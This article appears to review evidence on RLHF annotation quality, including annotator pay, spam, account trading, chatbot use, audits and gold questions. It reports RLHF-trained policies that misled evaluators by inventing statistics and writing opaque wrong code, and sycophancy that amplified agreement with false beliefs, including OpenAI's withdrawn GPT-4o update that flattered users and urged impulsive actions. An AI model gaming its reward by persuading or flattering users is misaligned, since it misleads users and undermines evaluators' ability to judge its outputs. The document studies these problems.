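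The evaluators had a financial reason to be careful. On the reading task they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task they earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem. That imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but approval rose:

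| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, evaluators made more errors after RLHF than they would have by guessing at random. Laziness doesn't explain the change, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

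The trained policies had become better at supporting wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented statistics and argued consistently for one option, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through its argument. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

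Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the policy's copy of each passage so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When the critics reran the original setup, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

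They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The older model or the lack of written reasoning must therefore have contributed to that pattern.

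The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the criticism, that shortened inputs are common in training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since an annotator who skips the passage also has only the argument to go on, and a reward model fitted to such labels would learn little about who is right. It is a weaker defence of the policy's shortened passages, because a policy that can't find the right answer has little way to increase its reward except through persuasion.

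The human results are still good evidence that careful, paid evaluators approve well-argued wrong answers when they have little time. The critics did not repeat that part of the study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were milder and affected about a third of the problem descriptions. But the rises in the table probably overstate the effect of RLHF when the policy has the information it needs to be right.

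### Agreement with the user

Annotators can also favour answers that match the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in preference data that Anthropic had collected, and that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. The tendency remained when they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

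Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference makes a policy more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between the two groups can push one group's scores above the other's. For each such pair, let P be the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer, and take the average of

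log(P / (1 − P))

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even if annotators favour agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correcting an obvious falsehood can outweigh many weak ones for agreement. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, and prefer the correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The average is then about −0.11, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

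Under weak optimisation, the covariance formula implies that training makes the model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect, even when corrections score better on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little to amplify.

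To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average.

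They also tested whether that gap predicts the effect of optimisation. With best-of-n sampling, agreement rose with n on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fell on the others. The model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. These experiments test how the reward model affects the policy. The claim that annotators' bias affects the reward rests on the proof, which assumes unlimited data, and the researchers did not measure the bias in the labels used to train the public reward models.

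Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users are in that position when they rate answers to their own prompts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

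The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the ratings score it two points below. The honest answer then gets the lower combined score if the ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

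OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts. Those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so a bias in the ratings would have made the update look better.

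An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives measurements or separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says users' saved memories also contributed in some cases.

The episode is better evidence about users than about paid annotators, a distinction Chandna and colleagues also draw. Users who enjoy flattery have a personal reason to reward it, which annotators labeling a stranger's conversation usually lack. Annotators may still pick the agreeable answer because checking the facts takes longer.

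## How annotators respond to pay and to quality checks

How long an annotator can afford to spend checking facts depends on how the company pays and scores them. Interviews, leaked documents, company statements and one controlled experiment provide evidence, of very uneven quality, on six responses:

| Response | What makes it profitable | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | Time limits, and a shared queue with too few tasks | Interviews with many workers |
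| Low-effort or nonsense answers | Payment for work that nobody has properly checked | Leaked company documents, reported second-hand |
| Having a chatbot do the task | Piece rates, short time limits and scores for agreement | An estimate from 2023, company statements and one worker's detailed admission |
| Renting or selling an account | Pay rates that depend on the worker's country | Undercover conversations with sellers |
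| Stretching billed time | Hourly pay | One company's reason for monitoring |
| Writing to please the reviewer | Payment only for work a reviewer approves | Inference from the pay rule |

### Time limits and unpaid hours

Google pays contractors such as GlobalLogic to rate its AI products. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One worker says she had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day, and that the pressure gave her panic attacks.

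Workers and companies sometimes disagree about how firms enforce such limits. In an earlier report by Fortune (2023), a rater said an AI system flagged people for taking their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen, one of its contractors, was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond.

For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a Verge and New York Magazine report, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Nearly all said that as a project went on, the work got harder, the time allowed got shorter and the pay fell. People across the industry told him this happens because an AI developer buys a batch of data, sees how it affects the model and then asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the data company has underestimated its costs, so it cuts pay or pushes workers to go faster.

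Mercor tracks its contractors' time to the second with software called Insightful. It can mark time as unproductive, which may reduce a worker's pay, and it prompts workers who have stopped typing to confirm that they are still working. One contractor, a television writer, told Dzieza that colleagues would mention on Slack that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task and be gone by the next day. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions. If he still ran over, he turned off the clock and finished the task unpaid.

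Hourly pay with a time limit can distort recorded hours in both directions. A worker who finishes early earns more by letting the clock run, while a worker who needs longer may stop the clock before finishing to avoid being removed. Both practices move recorded times toward the limit, so the company learns less about how long careful work takes.

The evidence for hidden hours is first-hand but comes from only a few people. The evidence for padding is weaker. Mint reports that Mercor uses the software to ensure that contractors are working during the hours they bill. The company evidently wants to prevent padding, but that does not show how much occurs.

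Unbilled hours also make a time limit look more generous than it is. A retail expert in Dzieza's report had her target time per task cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If a task really took eight hours and she billed only three and a half, her real hourly pay would fall by 56%, while the company's records would show that she met the target.

A shortage of tasks adds to the pressure. On one Mercor project, managers announced new work on Slack and contractors stopped whatever they were doing to claim it, watching a bar that showed how many tasks remained. When each task has a time limit, workers who want more paid hours have to claim more tasks before they run out. The communications specialist bianet interviewed said her project's workforce tripled around the time the client cut the time limit. Her billed time fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her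 last two weeks.

### Spam that earns money

Besides rushing, some contractors have submitted work that was not even an honest attempt at the task. Futurism describes internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the business magazine Inc., about a project called "Bulba Experts" that helped train Google's AI. Scale AI was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors working through the Scale-owned platforms Remotasks and Outlier flooded it with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". In many cases the spammers still got paid.

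Scale AI's own documents are fairly strong evidence that contractors submitted spam and that the company paid for some of it, since the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem there. The documents don't by themselves show that the spam reached Google's models.

A quality check has to catch most spam to make spamming unprofitable. Suppose a task pays a fixed amount per answer and takes an hour to do properly but ten minutes to fake. A spammer can then submit six fakes an hour, while an honest worker submits one real answer. If the company only withholds pay for the fakes it catches, it must catch more than five in six to make honest work pay better.

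Removing the spammer from the platform increases the penalty for being caught. The size of the increase depends on the value of the future work the spammer would lose and how easily they can get another account.

### The trade in accounts

Outlier recruits workers around the world and bases their pay on what is customary in each country. An account registered in Canada or Spain can therefore be worth far more than one in Kenya or India. Some people sell such accounts, while others keep them, have someone else do the tasks and split the pay.

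For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers posed as participants in the account trade. Under one false name, they tried to buy an account that the seller said paid $35 an hour. He asked for $70 but took $100 in two payments, then demanded another $50, and they never received the account.

They advertised under another name for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. At $35 an hour, an even split would give the worker and the owner $17.50 each, though the owner would do none of the work.

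These conversations are good evidence that people offer accounts and labour in this way, but weak evidence of how large the trade is. One man who recruited people to open accounts claimed to get ten a day ready for work. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters could not verify these claims, and both men had reasons to make their businesses sound large. The failed purchase also shows that an advertised price may not be real.

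If replacement accounts really cost about two hours' pay, removing accounts would do little to deter spammers. Losing an account can still matter to someone with a good arrangement. The man who worked on the Canadian account, for example, blamed suspensions on poor-quality work, so he had a reason to do the tasks well.

Even careful work on a rented account makes the company's records less reliable. Quality scores are tied to accounts, so if several people use one account, its score isn't accurate for any of them. If one person controls several accounts, the company may mistake that person's repeated judgements for independent agreement.

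AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it uses real-time behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it promptly investigates flagged accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had recently begun banning significantly more people.

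### How often annotators use chatbots

Annotators can save effort by using a chatbot under any pay rule, but they gain the most money from it when pay depends on finishing tasks quickly. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on a summarising task used language models. The workers were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The estimate covers only that task, in the early months of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how many people now use chatbots to compare answers or write for Mercor.

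Reporting from 2026 describes cases but gives no comparable rate. Dzieza writes that all data companies strictly forbid AI-generated work, because they sell verified human expertise, and that their employees describe a constant battle to screen it out. Mercor says it has caught some contractors, which confirms that the problem exists there but doesn't show how many it missed.

The retail expert's account shows how a time limit can lead to chatbot use. Her job was to write requests that an AI model would fail to answer correctly, and finding a model's weak spots takes time. When her target reached three and a half hours, she switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to phrase a request so that they could not answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the text sounded machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human. The company therefore received chatbots' suggestions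 in place of the expert knowledge of model failures it was paying for.

Her case also shows that when workers switch off Insightful to hide extra hours, it can no longer watch for chatbot use. The company then can't tell whether they spent that time reading the instructions or asking a chatbot.

### What chatbot suggestions do to labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how openly displayed suggestions change human labels. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 annotators through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. The annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from recorded community discussions. One set of 200 excerpts came from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Another 200 came from Boston discussions held before the city's 2021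 mayoral election.

Each annotator received about 20 excerpts, and five people labelled each one. A control group worked without help. For the New York excerpts, three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One group saw them as plain text, another as text that disclosed their AI origin, and the third as highlighted options in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with another model, Llama 3.1, and with the Boston excerpts.

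Annotators who saw suggestions from a language model were no faster, though the researchers had expected the suggestions to save time. On the New York excerpts, annotators averaged 54 seconds per item without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. These groups also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers.

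Annotators chose GPT-4's proposed labels much more often when they could see them. The share of proposed labels chosen by at least three of the five annotators rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the format. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the suggestions.

Some themes became much more common when annotators saw suggestions from GPT-4. Without suggestions, 4 of the 200 New York excerpts had a majority label saying that people based their vaccine decisions on data. With plain-text suggestions, 19 did. Someone studying these conversations would get a different idea of why people got vaccinated from each set of labels.

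Checks based on agreement could even reward this shift, because annotators who see the same suggestions agree more often. Schroeder and colleagues also mixed in questions that tested whether annotators understood the task. Annotators answered 11.6% of these questions wrong overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. A company could not have used these questions to detect the shift in the other labels.

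The shift also made the AI models look better. The researchers graded them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against an answer key from people who had worked without help, and 0.79 against one from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

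In RLHF, many annotators may consult the same chatbot and adopt the same mistakes, which buying more labels would not correct.

The experiment cannot show how large that effect would be. The annotators identified themes rather than choosing between chatbot answers. They also saw the suggestions openly, whereas someone secretly using a chatbot to save time might check its answer less carefully. Schroeder and colleagues leave open the possibility that experts are harder to sway than the general workers in this study. They also suggest testing whether people approve suggestions faster under a different pay scheme.

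### When a reviewer decides who gets paid

An annotator who is paid only for approved work has an incentive to write what the reviewer is likely to approve. That might mean following the reviewer's favourite format or avoiding an answer that is correct but hard to verify. This is an inference from the pay rule, and neither Dzieza nor bianet describes a worker who admits to doing it. bianet's account of colleagues who feared losing their contracts over a single badly rated task shows that the pressure exists.

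circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes an approval system at Outlier. The writer, a research engineer at an AI company, tells the story of a friend, R, who wrote mathematics questions and corrected a model's reasoning. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer. If the model solved a question quickly, the platform classed it as "too easy" and paid nothing for the time R had spent.

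The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task take the same time, average pay is at most $37.50 an hour. If a third of the time spent writing questions also goes unpaid because the model solves those questions, the average drops to about $29.

The "too easy" rule encourages workers to look for questions the model gets wrong, which is what the client wants, but gives them no reason to prefer a common type of error to an obscure one. Workers also earn less for their effort as models improve, because such questions become harder to find. A linguist who spoke to Dzieza went from submitting three or four pieces of work a week, on another project that required questions a model would fail, to struggling to submit one by late 2025.

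### The workers' case

Workers can reasonably argue that bad measurement causes some of this behaviour. A contractor who hides extra hours to meet an unrealistic target may be trying to do the task properly. The company's records show the contractor meeting the target but leave out the unpaid time it took.

Unpaid time also includes work that no quality score measures. R completed two hours of unpaid onboarding before he could start. The communications specialist in bianet's report could not bill for the hours she spent waiting for tasks. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, intrusive screen monitoring and misclassification of workers as independent contractors.

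Many workers also don't know what standard they have to meet. Dzieza's interviewees complained of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers. When one group asked for guidance, they received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the caption "Use your judgment". Workers who can't tell what counts as good work, but can see how long they are taking, have a clear reason to concentrate on speed.

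Companies often remove people without explanation. On Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, workers may learn they have lost their jobs only when they log in and find no tasks. Outlier told R that it could not give details of the violation for which it had deactivated his account. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) also reports complaints of opaque dismissals.

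Much of the turnover is unrelated to an individual's work. Longreads quotes Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who says she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". A Mercor spokeswoman told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job.

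Unpredictable work weakens the incentive to be careful because workers expect less future pay from keeping their jobs. The threat of removal encourages care only to the extent that care makes removal less likely. Suppose a careless worker has a 30% chance of removal this month and a careful one has a 20% chance. If keeping the account would bring in another $2,000, being careful is worth $200 in expected future pay. If the project will probably end soon and the account is worth only $200, being careful is worth $20. A worker paid by the task could easily earn more than $20 by rushing.

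Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their checks secret. Checco and colleagues showed in 2018 that workers who cooperate can recognise gold questions that a company reuses. Limiting contact between workers may make that harder, but it also prevents them from helping one another understand the instructions. Outlier forbids workers to talk to each other on its platform, according to circe. When Mercor moved thousands of people from a project paying $21 an hour to one paying $16 for the same job, it also removed their support channels and their ability to message one another directly.

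A company can tell workers what makes an answer good, and tell those it removes what kind of fault it found in their work, without revealing which questions were tests.

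## Measuring one annotator: expert audits, gold questions and repeated items

HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, includes two replies to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both start with simple platforms, move on to canopy beds and mention adjustable ones. Liu and colleagues cite this pair as an example in which they find it unclear which answer is better. If careful readers would split evenly between the two, either label can fairly reflect an annotator's preference, and a company that marks one label wrong is judging the annotator's taste.

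The company could instead test whether an annotator's labels improved the finished model, but one person's effect is usually too small to detect. Suppose an annotator supplies 1,000 of 100,000 labels and guesses every one without reading. Even if every pair has a clear winner, half the guesses will be right, so the error rate of the whole dataset rises by only half a percentage point. Going by the results of Gao, Alon and Metzler, that might lower the win rate by about half a point or less when noise is low. For each annotator, the company would need to train one policy with that person's labels and one without them, then collect about 80,000 judgements of each policy to detect a drop of half a point.

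### Expert audits

In an expert audit, a manager or senior annotator labels some of the pairs an annotator has already labelled, and the company counts how often the two agree. The attention-rate model predicts that count. An annotator with attention rate η chooses the first answer with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of people who would prefer it. Let pₑ be the probability that the expert chooses the first answer. If the two judge independently, the chance that both choose the first answer or both choose the second is

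P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Averaged over many pairs, this becomes

P(agree) = (1 + cη)/2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

c depends on how clear-cut the pairs are and how closely the expert's preferences match other people's. It is 1 if everyone, including the expert, prefers the same answer in every pair. For pairs like the warfarin one, where 90% of people prefer the short answer and the expert has a 90% chance of choosing it, c is 0.64. If both figures are 70%, c is 0.16, and even a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert only 58% of the time.

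If the expert tends to disagree with the majority, c is negative. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter answer but the expert prefers the longer one 70% of the time. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 42% of pairs, while an annotator who flips a coin agrees on 50%.

Even with a well-chosen expert, carelessness has little effect on the agreement rate. If c is 0.3, an annotator who reads every pair agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and one who reads 80% of the pairs agrees 62% of the time. To detect this difference of three percentage points, the company needs the expert to label about 1,000 pairs, which makes the difference equal to two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate).

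If the two rates are only two standard errors apart and the pass mark is halfway between them, about one careful annotator in six will fail by chance, and about one careless annotator in six will pass. Reducing both mistakes to about 2% would take 4,000 pairs.

Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest total error an audit could achieve on four preference datasets, where total error is the chance of passing an annotator who falls below the standard plus the chance of failing one who meets it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where the two responses in most pairs are close in quality, an audit needs roughly 100 to 500 pairs to bring this error down to a reasonable level. Far fewer are enough on the Skywork dataset, where most pairs have a clear winner.

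These figures are lower than 1,000 because the calculation is deliberately optimistic and assumes the audit can use the true preference probabilities, which no company knows. The researchers estimated them from reward models, or from scores given by people or GPT-4. An ordinary expert gives one label per pair, and that label is partly a matter of taste. If about 77% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, c is 0.3. An expert who always chose the more popular answer would raise c to 0.55, and about 270 pairs would then be enough to detect the same lapse.

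Audits are expensive even by the optimistic figures. Liu and colleagues consider an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week. An expert would have to relabel several hundred of them to assess that one person for one week, and a company that can afford this could pay the experts to label the data instead.

### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing annotators with themselves instead. In a self-consistency check, the company shows an annotator some pairs a second time and counts how often the two labels match. If the annotator guessed, the labels match half the time. If the annotator read the pair, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how inconsistent a careful person is. Together these give

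P(match) = (1 − η)/2 + η(1 − δ/2) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

This is the audit formula with 1 − δ in place of c, so a repeated pair gives the company more information than an audited one whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. If 1 − δ is 0.9, an annotator who reads every pair matches 95% of the time, and one who reads 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time. That difference equals two standard errors with about 60 repeated pairs, whereas the audit needs about 1,000 pairs. Repeated labels are also usually cheaper, because they come from the annotator rather than an expert.

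The advantage depends on δ being small, and Liu and colleagues assumed its value. They compared the two methods in a simulation, without repeated labels from real annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them, includes some real repeated labels. Ten participants compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

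In the formula, 68% corresponds to (1 − δ)η = 0.36. If the participants read everything, 1 − δ is 0.36, far below 0.9. With that value, distinguishing an annotator who reads every pair from one who reads 80% of them would take about 700 repeats, and repeated items would lose most of their advantage over an audit.

This estimate is rough. Participants could also rate two answers "about the same", and giving that rating the second time apparently counted as a mismatch, which makes them look less consistent than the formula assumes. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The participants were not professional annotators, and the pairs differed mainly in how they used personal information, which people may have no settled view about.

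The same study gives a reason to doubt that δ is constant. Participants chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. This difference is what one would expect, though the sample is small enough that chance could explain it. If careful people are less consistent on close pairs, repeated items lose power on the datasets where expert audits are weakest.

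The formula also assumes that an annotator who reads a pair the first time will read it the second time. If attention instead varies at random between readings, both readings are careful with probability η², so an annotator who reads 80% of pairs gives matching answers 79% of the time, not 86%. The lower match rate makes inattention easier to detect, but a company using the original formula would estimate the attention rate at 64% instead of 80%.

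Careful annotators can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that many people who answered the same survey questions at different times gave almost random answers on some political issues, apparently because they had no opinion to report. Similarly, an annotator asked which of two greetings is better may read both closely and still have no preference. If a company cuts the annotator's pay for inconsistency in such a case, it penalizes them for a badly chosen pair.

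### Habits that pass the test

An annotator who always picks the longer answer gives the same label every time a pair is repeated. If 1 − δ is 0.9, a perfect record of matches implies an attention rate of 111%, so the company would rank this annotator above every careful colleague. The following table shows the results each check would give for four kinds of annotator. The assumptions are that 70% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, that the expert's preferences follow the same odds, and that the longer answer is the more popular one half the time.

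| Annotator | Agrees with an expert | Matches on repeats, same order | Matches on repeats, answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every pair | 58% | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin on 20% of pairs | 56% | 86% | 86% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Swapping the two answers when an item is repeated exposes annotators who always pick the first one, at no extra cost. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were. It repeated pairs with the answers in reverse order after a substantial delay, which makes it harder for annotators to remember and copy their earlier ratings.

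Swapping the answers cannot expose a preference for length, and an expert audit can do so only in some datasets. In the table, the annotator who always picks the longer answer agrees with the expert eight percentage points less often than a careful annotator, a difference that takes about 160 pairs to detect. But if the longer answer is the more popular one in 70% of pairs, the annotator who always picks it agrees with the expert 58% of the time, the same rate as the careful annotator.

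Some consistent habits come from an honest reading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". The annotator reads every pair and gives stable answers, but to a different question from the one the company meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing how different groups respond to several items meant to measure the same thing, or asking annotators how they interpret the instructions. Interviewing annotators may be the cheapest of these checks, and it also gives the company a chance to rewrite an unclear instruction.

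### Choosing gold questions

Audits are expensive partly because an expert's work on one annotator's pairs is of little use for measuring anyone else. To spread the cost, a company can have experts settle the answers to a fixed set of pairs once, then give those pairs to every annotator as gold questions. It can also choose pairs with an obvious winner, which brings c close to 1. An annotator who reads everything then gets nearly all of them right, and one who flips a coin on 20% of them gets 90% right. With about 36 questions, that difference equals two standard errors.

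*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two criteria for the pairs used as gold questions. The correct answer must be highly certain, because a mistake on a pair that divides opinion could be a difference in taste. The pair must also look like the rest of the work, because annotators who can recognise gold questions can work carefully on those alone. The researchers suggest using a few dozen to a hundred, since annotators can learn to recognise a smaller set.

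The researchers select the gold questions with a reward model, keeping the pairs where its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. To test the method, they compared a public reward model's predictions with the existing labels in six datasets. On most of them, the predictions matched more than 90% of the labels for the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about. At a 92% match rate, four answers in a set of 50 gold questions would contradict the recorded preference. The researchers say human experts can filter the reward model's choices before the company uses them.

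The two criteria also pull against each other. In a dataset made up mostly of close calls, the pairs with the most certain answers are unusually easy, and an annotator may do well on them while guessing on the rest. The basic attention-rate model rules this out because it gives each annotator the same chance of a lapse on every pair. But Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a second model, in which low effort shrinks the difference an annotator perceives between two answers:

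P(Z = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here θ is the annotator's effort, from 0 to 1, and r is the answer's true reward. In this model, if a fully committed annotator would get a gold question right 99.99% of the time, an annotator who puts in half the effort still gets it right 99% of the time. But on an ordinary pair where 70% of people prefer the same answer, the half-effort annotator chooses that answer only 60% of the time. Gold questions are much better at detecting an annotator who skips pairs at random than one who skims every pair.

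### The Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The instructions said that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

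For 45 annotators, the test questions were the two pairs the reward model was most certain about, with probabilities above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt telling them which answer to select. Survey designers often use instructions like these to check attention. The researchers then measured how often each annotator chose the expected answer on the other seven pairs:

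| Test questions | Both right | At least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question separated better annotators from worse ones, and the gap was wider for the questions the reward model chose. The researchers conclude that these questions identify good annotators better. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5 with seven scored pairs per person and 45 people per group.

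They also suggest that realistic gold questions may affect how carefully annotators work. The gaps don't test this, because each gap is between annotators who saw the same kind of question. Testing it would require comparing the two groups' average accuracy, preferably alongside a third group that saw no gold questions.

The added instructions may also have been a poor comparison. One test prompt asks how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. In the version the researchers print, annotators are instructed to select the second answer, which explains how to do it, although they had been told to choose the safer one. Someone who compared both answers carefully but missed the instruction would have failed the check. That could help explain why people who failed this version did slightly better on the other pairs than those who failed the realistic one.

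### When gold questions share the reward model's taste

Annotators may do well on these gold questions because they read carefully or because they tend to agree with the reward model's ratings. The Prolific experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers chose the seven scored pairs partly by keeping those where a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%. An annotator who tends to agree with the reward model would therefore tend to score well on both the gold questions and the other pairs. That alone could produce a wider gap than would appear with questions that test only whether someone followed an instruction.

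A biased reward model can select a biased test even if every answer in the key is correct. The reward model described earlier, fitted to labels from annotators who chose the longer answer whenever they weren't paying attention, gives 0.64 points for being the better answer and 0.68 for being the longer one. When the longer answer is better, it gets 1.32 points, and the model predicts that 79% of people will prefer it. When the shorter answer is better, the points nearly cancel, and the prediction is close to 50%. The most confident predictions are therefore all for pairs where the longer answer is better. If the test uses those pairs, an expert who checks the key will find no errors, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer will get a perfect score.

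A company that rewards annotators for passing this test would keep more people with the length habit, and their labels would reinforce it in the next reward model. None of the studies described here tested whether this happens, but reward models do differ systematically from people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, public reward models predicted people's clear preferences correctly only 58.8% of the time on average. Automatic evaluators, including these reward models, were also substantially more likely than the participants to favour answers that used personal information. If a company used one of these reward models to select gold questions for this task, it could reward annotators for liking personalised answers.

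The simplest remedy is to balance the gold questions so that the shorter answer is clearly better in half of them. The company can do the same for formatting, confident tone and agreement with the user. A length-biased reward model gives low-confidence predictions on these pairs, so people may have to find or write them.

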